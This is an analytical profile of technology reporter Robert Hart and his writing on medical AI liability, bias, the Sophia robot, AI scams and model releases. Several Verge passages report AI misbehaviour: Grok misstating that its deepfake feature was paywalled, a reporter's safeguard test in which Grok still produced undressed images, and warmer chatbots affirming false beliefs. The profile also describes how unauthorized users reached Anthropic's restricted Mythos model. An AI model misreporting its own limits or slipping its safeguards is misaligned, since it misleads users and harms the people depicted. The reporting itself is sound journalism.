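# Robert Hart, technology and science reporter at Forbes and The Verge

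## Who is Robert Hart, and what did he write about AI before Forbes?

Robert Hart is a London-based journalist who covers artificial intelligence for The Verge, an American technology news site. He has freelanced for Quartz, Slate, Wired, Time and The Guardian. He has worked as a features writer on privacy for Lexology, a legal news service, and as a senior reporter at Forbes. The Verge hired him in 2025 (Roush, *Hart now covering AI for The Verge*, 2025). The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds and trains journalists who cover AI, has supported his work at The Verge with a Senior Fellowship.

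### Education and early work

Hart earned degrees in natural sciences and in the history and philosophy of science at Downing College, Cambridge. Historians and philosophers of science study how scientific ideas become accepted, what counts as evidence for them, and how science and society affect each other.

Hart's author page at Quartz, a business news site that published him as Robert David Hart, describes him as a journalist and researcher interested in emerging technology, especially AI and synthetic biology. The World Economic Forum lists him as a "researcher and writer" interested in emerging technology, security and medicine. Neither organisation names an institution where he did research. Several people share his name, but the Quartz writer appears to be the Verge reporter, because Roush's list of the reporter's freelance outlets includes Quartz and the three other publications named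 on the Quartz page.

*Should You Be Able to Patent an Organism?*, published on 7 April 2017 in Slate's *Futurography* series on new technologies, is about synthetic biology, the engineering of living things from sequences of genetic material. Hart wrote that the field had inherited two different attitudes to sharing. Biotechnology companies patent heavily and keep their laboratories closed to protect the large sums they spend before a product reaches the market. Programmers and engineers, whose methods synthetic biologists borrow, share more often. J. Craig Venter, who announced the first synthetic cell in 2010, sought broad patents on the work. The Nobel laureate John Sulston objected that no evidence showed innovation needed such protection. Hart's example of the open approach was iGEM, a student competition that maintains the largest public collection of DNA parts. He expected a compromise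 in which the parts stay free and companies patent the complicated things they build from them.

He then discussed who would profit. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the gains from genetic resources with the countries that provide them, seemed to apply to physical samples, but biologists could increasingly work from digital sequences alone. Jonathan Low, who reposted the article on his blog six days later, read it as a question about the purpose of public research money. Hart favored wider access, though he said so mildly and only at the end. In this article, commercial secrecy limits who can take part in research. Hart returned to the subject in his writing on AI, where secrecy stops people from finding out why a machine made a mistake.

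### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Hart's AI writing for Quartz in 2017 and 2018 includes three opinion pieces and one reported feature, which mostly presents the views of people he interviewed. He wrote about liability for medical AI in both forms.

The opinion piece appeared in Quartz in May 2017. Hart began with the mistakes doctors make. He called medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States and said that Britain's National Health Service misdiagnosed up to one patient in six. He thought AI could bring those numbers down. He cited systems that matched specialists at diagnosing skin cancer and a rare eye condition in children, and others that beat doctors at identifying certain lung cancers. Those results were on narrow tasks. As of late 2026, AI systems outperform generalist physicians on hard simulated cases in which the AI has to ask the questions and order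 the tests itself.

When a doctor misdiagnoses a patient, the doctor is normally responsible, and when a device fails, its manufacturer or operator is. In 2017, doctors were supposed to use AI as an aid to their own judgement, so they remained responsible. Hart doubted that they could take that responsibility, because many AI systems are black boxes whose reasons for a given output nobody can inspect or understand. Even doctors with the technical skill to examine a system often couldn't, because companies treated the algorithm as a trade secret and the training data was closed for commercial reasons or to protect patients' privacy. Hart also expected doctors to challenge the software less as they came to rely on it.

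If the doctor cannot take all the blame, someone else has to take some of it, and Hart went through the candidates:

- The software. A court cannot punish a program or collect compensation from it, and patients would hardly find the result satisfying.
- The designers. Hundreds of people may work on one system, far in time and place from the clinic. Hart's example was IBM's Watson, which its researchers built to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and which IBM later sold for clinical decisions. He thought it unreasonable to blame people who had taught a machine trivia for its failings as a medical adviser, and he feared that the threat of blame would keep talent out of the field.
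- The company that runs the system, which for Watson means IBM. Patients would at least know whom to pursue. But where the company has made no design error and done nothing improper, Hart compared this to making a carmaker pay for every accident that involves one of its cars, and he warned that firms would leave the business.

He did not choose among them. He ended by arguing that uncertainty about responsibility makes patients lose trust, puts doctors in a difficult position, and may also scare off investors.

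The Watson example excuses the people who built the quiz machine, but not the people at IBM who later adapted it for hospitals, because they knew what it was for. The comparison with cars has a similar flaw. We blame drivers for most accidents because they can see the road, but Hart had just argued that doctors cannot see how the software works.

The trade press quickly picked up the article. Fierce Healthcare covered it alongside a ten-year deal, then a week old, under which Partners HealthCare and GE Healthcare would develop medical AI together. Pearson named Hart as the author in *Who sues whom when AI misleads medical diagnosticians?*, published by Radiology Business, and quoted his passage on secret algorithms and closed data for an audience of radiologists.

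In 2018 Hart asked three legal scholars and a former NHS doctor about the same problem for the Quartz article *Who's to blame when a machine botches your surgery?*. Despite the title, most of its cases concern diagnosis and prescription. The legal scholars explained how liability works, and the former doctor, Matthew Fenech of the think tank Future Advocacy, didn't want health care to adopt Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things.

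Their central concept is the standard of care, which Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, defined as what any reasonable doctor would be expected to do. A doctor who departs from it has to justify the decision, while one who keeps to it has not necessarily done anything wrong, even if the patient is harmed. Hart gives the example of an algorithm that diagnoses a bacterial infection, checks the patient's records and prescribes a routine antibiotic, but the patient has an allergy that neither the patient nor the records had revealed. Nobody is at fault, because a competent human would have written the same prescription.

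Companies sell medical AI as a "decision aid". Charlotte Tschider, a fellow in health and intellectual property law at DePaul University, conceded that the label is partly a way for companies to shield themselves, but she thought doctors could also learn from it that the law expects them to challenge the machine. They have to weigh its output against test results, the patient's history and perhaps a colleague's opinion. Doctors are liable because they make the final judgement. Froomkin said a doctor who uses AI as decision support is "100% liable". Liability shifts to the developer when the product is demonstrably faulty, as with software that misreads blood pressure every weekend, but Froomkin thought courts would seldom reach that point while a health professional stands between the machine and the patient.

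Tschider compared the careless doctor to a surgeon who sees that the scalpel is bent and cuts anyway. The comparison is imperfect because a surgeon can see a bent scalpel, but a doctor may not be able to see a fault in an AI system. Nicholson Price, then an assistant professor of law at the University of Michigan, told Hart that there is an "inherent opacity" about what anyone can know of these systems. Hart then asked whether doctors can truly be liable for a tool whose workings they do not know. None of his interviewees resolved this question. Price called the law uncertain and untested, and Hart expected the first serious court cases to concern self-driving cars.

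Froomkin foresaw a harder problem if AI performs so well that using it becomes the standard of care. Doctors would then be legally safest following the machine, and would take a personal risk by overruling it even when it was wrong. He suggested that legislators might have to change liability law to protect doctors who disagree with the software.

Price found the idea of making the AI itself liable, as a legal person, "a little weird", since a program has no money and can't be imprisoned. Price pointed out that IBM does have plenty of money. Froomkin went further and called the idea a liability shield that wouldn't benefit the public. Hart compared suits against AI companies to ordinary product-liability cases, including one that hundreds of British patients brought in October 2017 against the maker of allegedly defective hip replacements. The court ruled against them in May 2018.

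Price also speculated that, in the distant future, regulators might license an AI to practise medicine, as they license oncologists, and withdraw the licence after too many mistakes. This would avoid the problem of punishing software, because a regulator can take a system out of use without making it suffer or pay. But it would not compensate the injured patient, so a person or company able to pay would still have to be liable for the harm.

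In 2017 Hart stated as fact that medical error is the third leading cause of death in the United States; in 2018 he was more careful and attributed the ranking to "some experts". He had doubted in the opinion piece that suing the company would work, but wrote in the feature that it might make sense given the state of machine learning. His interviewees gave a firmer answer about doctors than he had, partly because they were describing the law and he had been asking who ought to be blamed.

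### Skewed data and the patients it leaves out

A black box can also hide a pattern of errors that falls on some patients more than others. Hart made this argument in July 2017 in an opinion piece that Nextgov republished as *If You’re Not a White Male, Artificial Intelligence’s Use in Health Care...*

Hart traces bias in medical AI back to clinical trials. Researchers who run trials tend to select against women, older people and patients with more than one illness, and often exclude pregnant women altogether. Doctors therefore know most about white men. Women suffer more side effects from drugs, and are less likely to get the right treatment for a heart attack because their symptoms differ from the "typical" ones, which are men's. An AI trained on this record will make its best decisions for the people best represented in it. Since neither the algorithm nor the data is open to inspection,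 doctors and patients may find the resulting bias harder to notice and contest than the bias already in medicine.

Hart also pointed to the digital divide. Poorer and older people use fewer of the devices and services that generate health data, so developers calibrate their systems for the young and the urban. He thought giving everyone else access within ten years would be too late. This is the weakest step in his argument, because developers can retrain a system on new data, and he gave no reason why they would not.

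Hart said that careful developers could use AI to remove some of the human bias in medicine. He thought the problem was rooted in medical research and in unequal health care generally, and would carry over into AI.

Later evidence supports Hart's main point. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study *AI-driven healthcare* summarises, found that an algorithm used to help manage care for millions of US patients systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. It used spending on patients' care to estimate their needs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm scored Black patients as healthier. Unequal care produced the misleading figures, as Hart's account would predict, but he had stressed a different cause. The algorithm's design treated cost as a measure of illness, so it is hard to blame the whole problem on medical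 research.

### The robot citizen

In a 2018 opinion piece for Quartz, Hart criticized Saudi Arabia for granting citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017. He called the move a cheap and highly effective publicity stunt. He also found it insulting because women in the country still needed a male guardian to make financial and legal decisions.

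His first objection was that when a government presents Sophia as a citizen, it gives the public an exaggerated idea of what AI can do. Sophia looks the way people imagine an advanced robot, which Hart attributed to its maker David Hanson's earlier work on animatronics for Disney. But its intelligence was limited, its answers were scripted, and it was far behind the best work in leading laboratories. Hart feared that policymakers who believed the exaggeration would write bad rules when good ones were already needed because of reports of racist and sexist AI.

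Hart's second objection concerned human rights. If Sophia is a citizen, he reasoned, it presumably has a citizen's rights, including freedom from slavery. Yet he presumed that Hanson Robotics paid it no wages and had altered it without its consent. Nobody had worked out what would happen if it committed a crime or sought asylum abroad. Hart raised these problems to show that no one had meant the Saudi gesture seriously, not because he believed the robot was a victim.

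Hart quotes Hanson as replying that Sophia is "basically alive". Hart countered that Sophia's responses are scripted and that it would struggle to pass the British citizenship test, which a third of Britons reportedly fail. He also cited Joanna Bryson, an AI and ethics researcher at the University of Bath, who had told The Verge that such a citizen appeals to people because it is a supposed equal they can switch off. Hart then argued that people who get used to ignoring the rights of one nominal citizen may find it easier to ignore those of real ones.

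He offered no evidence for that habit, and it seems to conflict with his first objection. Hart wrote that nobody treated Sophia as a real citizen and that everyone saw through the stunt. If so, it is hard to see how the stunt could have misled the public much. People might laugh at the citizenship and still think too highly of the robot, but Hart did not make that argument.

The worry about cheapening human rights has held up better. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality and superintelligence, lists Sophia's citizenship among several symbolic gestures of 2017 and warns that equating AI with oppressed humans can trivialise the achievement of human rights. Hart would presumably agree, although he had called Sophia a slave "elevated to celebrity", which is close to the comparison the paper warns against. He conceded that technology might one day advance so far that people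 would have to consider robot citizenship seriously, but it clearly had not done so by 2018.

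## What did he cover at Forbes and Lexology, and when did AI become part of it?

At Forbes, Hart led breaking news coverage of science, technology and health from the London desk, according to Roush. AI is one of many subjects within that brief.

Breaking news was also very different in form from his opinion pieces for Quartz. Breaking news reporters write short articles within hours of an event, usually from statements, documents and other outlets' reporting. They seldom have time to test claims or interview many people. They still decide which claims to attribute, what background to add and whom to ask for a response, but they don't normally argue for a view. Readers would therefore learn less about Hart's opinion of AI from many breaking news articles on the subject than from one of his Quartz columns.

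The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is a good example of what a technology reporter on such a desk might have to cover. The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The release's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Their one-sentence statement gave no probability of extinction and did not call the dangers equally large. Even a reporter in a hurry could notice that difference by reading the sentence, and could mention that some signatories ran companies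 that were building the technology, but working out whether the warning was right would take a much longer article.

Roush gives no dates for the Forbes job and names none of Hart's articles there, so it is unclear whether Hart covered the statement. It is also unclear whether he moved towards AI gradually or turned to it after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His Quartz articles show that he was interested in AI well before either job, but it became his whole beat only when The Verge hired him.

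At Lexology, Hart wrote features on privacy, a subject close to his earlier writing on the closed data behind medical AI. It is uncertain whether he took the Lexology job before or after Forbes, and the two may have overlapped.

Quartz's undated author page, *Robert David Hart*, does not mention Forbes, Lexology or Time, so he probably started writing for those three later, though this is weak evidence. The page mentions Wired, so the Wired credit in Roush's announcement is not evidence that he freelanced between Forbes and The Verge. The Time credit could equally date from that gap or from years earlier.

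## How did he come to The Verge, and what has he reported there?

Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, announced on 11 September 2025 that The Verge had hired Hart to cover AI from London. According to the announcement, his beat includes the social and ethical side of AI, its uses in health and science, policy, safety threats, and frontier labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build the most capable models. His Quartz articles discussed technology companies mainly as possible defendants, whereas at The Verge he follows them week by week.

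In early June 2026, his author page at The Verge, *Robert Hart*, still listed him as an AI reporter and a current Tarbell Senior Fellow. It is unclear whether he still held either position in December 2026.

Hart writes short news articles for The Verge, as well as longer ones that the site labels "Report", which draw more on his own interviews and searches. He also writes for a weekly Verge newsletter and posts items of a few sentences on the site.

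### The Tarbell Senior Fellowship

The Tarbell Center pays fellows a stipend while they report on AI in established newsrooms. The program lasts twelve months, with ten weeks of training, a week-long summit in the San Francisco Bay Area and a nine-month placement. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* advertised early-career placements from September 2025 to May 2026, which fellows could extend to as much as 24 months. Hart joined The Verge in September 2025. If he was on the same timetable, either he got an extension or his author page was out of date by June.

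Senior Fellows need at least five years' experience in journalism or AI. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* lists pay of $90,000 to $110,000 for them and $60,000 to $80,000 for other fellows. They also give extra time to mentoring and workshops, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Tarbell Fellowship Opens 2026 Applications for Aspiring AI Journalists*. These terms are for the round after Hart's, and he may have received less, since early-career fellows got at most $50,000 in 2025.

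On a fundraising page, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism named The Verge among its host newsrooms and said that an unnamed donor would match other people's gifts up to $200,000.

The center also gives grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual reporting projects. Creative Writing News reports that donors have no influence on editorial decisions about grant-funded work and that the journalists keep complete autonomy. Fellows, by contrast, work inside a newsroom, so The Verge's editors presumably decide what Hart covers and what they publish. The Verge discloses the fellowship in his biography and article credits.

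### Testing Grok

In January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X partly restricted image editing in Grok, its built-in chatbot, after users had flooded the platform with nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes of adults and children. Grok's replies indicated that the feature was now behind a paywall. Hart reported in *No, Grok hasn’t paywalled its deepfake image feature* that this was untrue and that people could still make the images.

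Musk later said that Grok had stopped making sexualized images of people without their consent. In February a Verge reporter tested this by uploading photographs of himself and asking Grok to remove his clothes. Grok produced the images for free in its app, through the chatbot on X and on its website. The reporter was very probably Hart, who had been covering the restrictions, though Engadget's account of the test, *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, does not name the reporter.

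By using his own photographs, the reporter could run the test without harming anyone else. X could reply that he had consented to the pictures, but that would work only if Grok could tell that the man asking was the man in the photographs. This seems unlikely, since a stranger could have uploaded the same files. The test shows that the safeguards had a large gap, though one man's pictures cannot show how often they fail or whether they protect women.

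Testing a product gets around some of the secrecy Hart had complained about while at Quartz, although a test won't explain why the product behaves as it does.

### Easy money with AI

In April 2026 Hart looked into advertisements for Manus, an AI agent company that Meta had bought for $2 billion the year before. The advertisements promoted finding a local business with a bad website or none, having AI build a new one, and then phoning the owner to sell it. Hart (2026) reported in *Meta is running get-rich-quick ads for its AI tools* that one video called the scheme an "easy side hustle" that took less than ten minutes and could bring in $5,000 a month.

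He found a network of accounts on TikTok and Instagram posting nearly identical videos. Most of the accounts were a few months old, had posted only about Manus, and appeared to belong to people in their late teens or early twenties. Most posts got few reactions, though some had tens of thousands of likes, comments and shares. The accounts often obscured their ties to the company, but a few listed what looked like real names, which led Hart to the LinkedIn profiles of contractors who made content for Manus. One profile described a contract to lead 10 to 20 creators and coach them in going viral.

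Manus spokesperson Ronghui Li confirmed that the accounts belonged to a paid program. Li said the creators were responsible for disclosing the payments and that Manus did not endorse exaggerated earnings claims. Li did not answer when Hart asked what evidence the company had for the earnings in the videos.

Legal specialists told Hart that the undisclosed payments probably broke the law in several jurisdictions. Sonal Patel Oliva, an advertising lawyer at the firm Fieldfisher, said British regulators require clear labels on paid content. Alexandros Antoniou, a law professor at the University of Essex, said vague references to a brand "won't cut it", and that the earnings claims were riskier for the company than the missing labels. After Hart contacted TikTok, most of the videos disappeared from the platform.

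Most of the article is evidence and other people's judgement, but Hart gives his own view in an aside. When a creator promises that there is "literally no limit" to the earnings, he suggests that they are limited by the number of businesses willing to buy a website from a stranger. The headline blames Meta more directly than his findings do. Meta owned Manus throughout the campaign, and one advertisement came from an account called "Manus AI by Meta", but Manus wouldn't say whether Meta knew about the program, and Meta did not reply. By the time the article appeared, Chinese regulators had blocked the acquisition and Meta faced having to undo it.

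A day earlier, Hart had written a news article on a similar subject, AI-generated videos of Taylor Swift and Rihanna that scammers were using on TikTok. In one, a fake Swift urged viewers to sign up for something called TikTok Pay. For this article, he relied on findings from Copyleaks, an authentication company. He attributed the claims to Copyleaks but did not mention that a company in that business benefits when people worry about fakes.

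### The dog and the vaccine

Hart's article *No, ChatGPT did not cure a dog's cancer* disputes a story that *The Australian* reported and many people shared as proof that AI could revolutionise medicine. Paul Conyngham, an Australian technology entrepreneur, said that ChatGPT had helped save his dog Rosie from cancer after chemotherapy failed and vets had no further options. In the subheading, The Verge grants that a sick dog, a desperate owner and some chatbots made a great story, but calls the science "much messier". The headline begins with "No", as did that of Hart's January article on Grok. AInauten's digest of the article, *ChatGPT did not cure a dog's cancer* (2026), dates it to 18 March.

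The viral version combines several claims. Rosie might have improved for reasons other than the vaccine, and even if the vaccine worked, ChatGPT might not deserve much of the credit. A single dog, with no untreated animals for comparison, is weak evidence for the vaccine's effect or ChatGPT's contribution.

OpenAI's leaders still promoted the story after Hart's article. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026) reported on 29 March that Weil had described Conyngham's use of ChatGPT and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as "a glimpse of the future". Altman wrote that his "coolest meeting" of the week had been with Conyngham. Neither mentioned the lack of evidence that the vaccine had worked.

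### Models too dangerous to release

For several weeks in the spring of 2026, Anthropic told the public that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too good at cybersecurity for general release. It offered the model to selected companies for testing. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized users had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced the testing plan. Two days later, Hart asked how far Anthropic was to blame in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*.

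The group found Mythos by making an educated guess about where it was online. They used information about Anthropic's other models that hackers had exposed in an earlier breach of Mercor, a company that makes AI training data. They also used the access one member had through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group had not stolen the model or used any sophisticated method to break in.

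Hart interviewed two specialists. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said that no company is ever completely secure and that people are often the weakest link. But she also thought the episode showed how many people might be able to get in without much technical skill. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said the industry had routinely dealt with such failures for 20 years. He added that Anthropic can log and track how people use its models.

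Hart concluded from this that Anthropic should have prepared for such a guess, because the Mercor breach was public before the company released Mythos. He inferred that Anthropic could not have been monitoring use closely enough, since a reporter rather than the company discovered the intruders. He also argued that Anthropic had made Mythos a target by advertising it as unusually powerful.

His first conclusion is the best supported. The second is less certain, because the group had avoided cybersecurity tasks, partly to keep from alerting Anthropic, and someone with a contractor's access may look ordinary in a log. In Hart's favor, so few organisations were supposed to have Mythos that an unexpected user should have been easier to notice. The third is a little unfair. A company that withholds a model has to give a reason, and saying that the model is dangerous will attract hackers, however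 modestly the company says it.

Hart was wary of Anthropic's description of Mythos too. He wrote that the company has a habit of using alarming language that is hard to examine, such as its suggestions that Claude might be conscious. But he also cited Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who said that Mythos had found hundreds of bugs in Firefox 150. Hart's criticism applies however dangerous the model is, because Anthropic either guarded a dangerous model badly or invited the attention for no good reason by exaggerating.

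The word in the headline comes from Hüsch, who called the breach "really a humiliation" for a company that presents itself as the responsible one. The headline states Hüsch's opinion as fact. The line below it says there is "no good excuse", but Hart is less harsh in his own text, where he allows for some bad luck and calls the mistake "hard to justify".

A week later OpenAI announced its own restricted cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for trusted "cyber defenders". Hart wrote a short news item based on a post by Altman, noting that OpenAI had not published technical details or said who would get the model first. He called the announcement part of a growing trend of companies "branding" their best models too dangerous for the public. He also wrote, in his own voice, that Anthropic had "bungled" the secure release of Mythos.

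The same item cited a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. They worried about security, but also that extra demand would make it harder for the government to use the model. The second worry has nothing to do with public safety, so it is too simple to describe the dispute as a cautious government restraining a reckless company.

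### News, newsletters and short posts

In April 2026 Hart reported that China had suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, which prevented companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, expanding to new cities or starting new trials. The month before, dozens of robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu had stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Hart took the story from Bloomberg, which cited unnamed people, and added no opinion.

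Hart gave more context when the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its V4 model on 24 April. He attributed the claim that V4 could compete with the leading American systems to DeepSeek, noted that the company had not disclosed the training costs or the hardware, and added that US officials had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips.

His product news varies more in how critical it is. When Character.AI, a company facing lawsuits over its chatbots' conversations with teenagers, launched a mode for role-playing inside classic novels, Hart reminded readers of the accusations and said the launch looked like an attempt to play safer. His article on Yelp, the business review site, was gentler. The headline said Yelp was making its chatbot "way more useful", but Hart relied on a press release and a company executive and did not report trying the new version. He was more careful in a short post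 from around December 2025 on Opera's AI browser Neon, citing The Verge's own trial two months earlier, in which the browser had not lived up to the hype.

Hart also contributes to The Stepback, The Verge's weekly newsletter, which explains one technology story per issue. His *Humanoid robots are coming. Eventually?*, listed in The Verge's *The Stepback newsletter*, dates from around the end of 2025. He had covered humanoids in 2018 by writing about Sophia. By the time of the newsletter piece, interest in them came from China, which saw them as a source of economic growth, and from Musk, who wanted a "robot army". Hart (2026) covered chatbot security in *Hackers are learning to exploit chatbot ‘personalities’* for the 24 May issue.

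In the spring of 2026, Hart also wrote about AI in everyday life online. In one article, he reported that AI "content creators" were getting harder to spot and that social media platforms were struggling with them. In another, he tried to find out whether a cannabis vape called Gudtrip existed. Its sellers promised AI features and Bitcoin for smoking it.

His short posts usually summarise someone else's work and add a remark. In one, he reported on a University of Oxford study in *Nature*, which found that chatbots trained to be warmer made more factual errors and agreed more often with false beliefs, while colder ones did not lose accuracy in the same way. When an X user claimed that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had earned them $16.88, Hart pointed out that the work had reportedly taken 22 hours and that nobody knew the cost of running it. In a post on reports that Amazon might invest $10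 billion in OpenAI, he added that Amazon was already a major investor in Anthropic.

The posts have little room for argument, so it can be hard to tell how serious Hart is. In one, he wrote that AI was helping people file lawsuits without expensive lawyers but also flooding already overworked courts. He asked, "Maybe it's time for AI judges?" but did not say who would be responsible for their mistakes.
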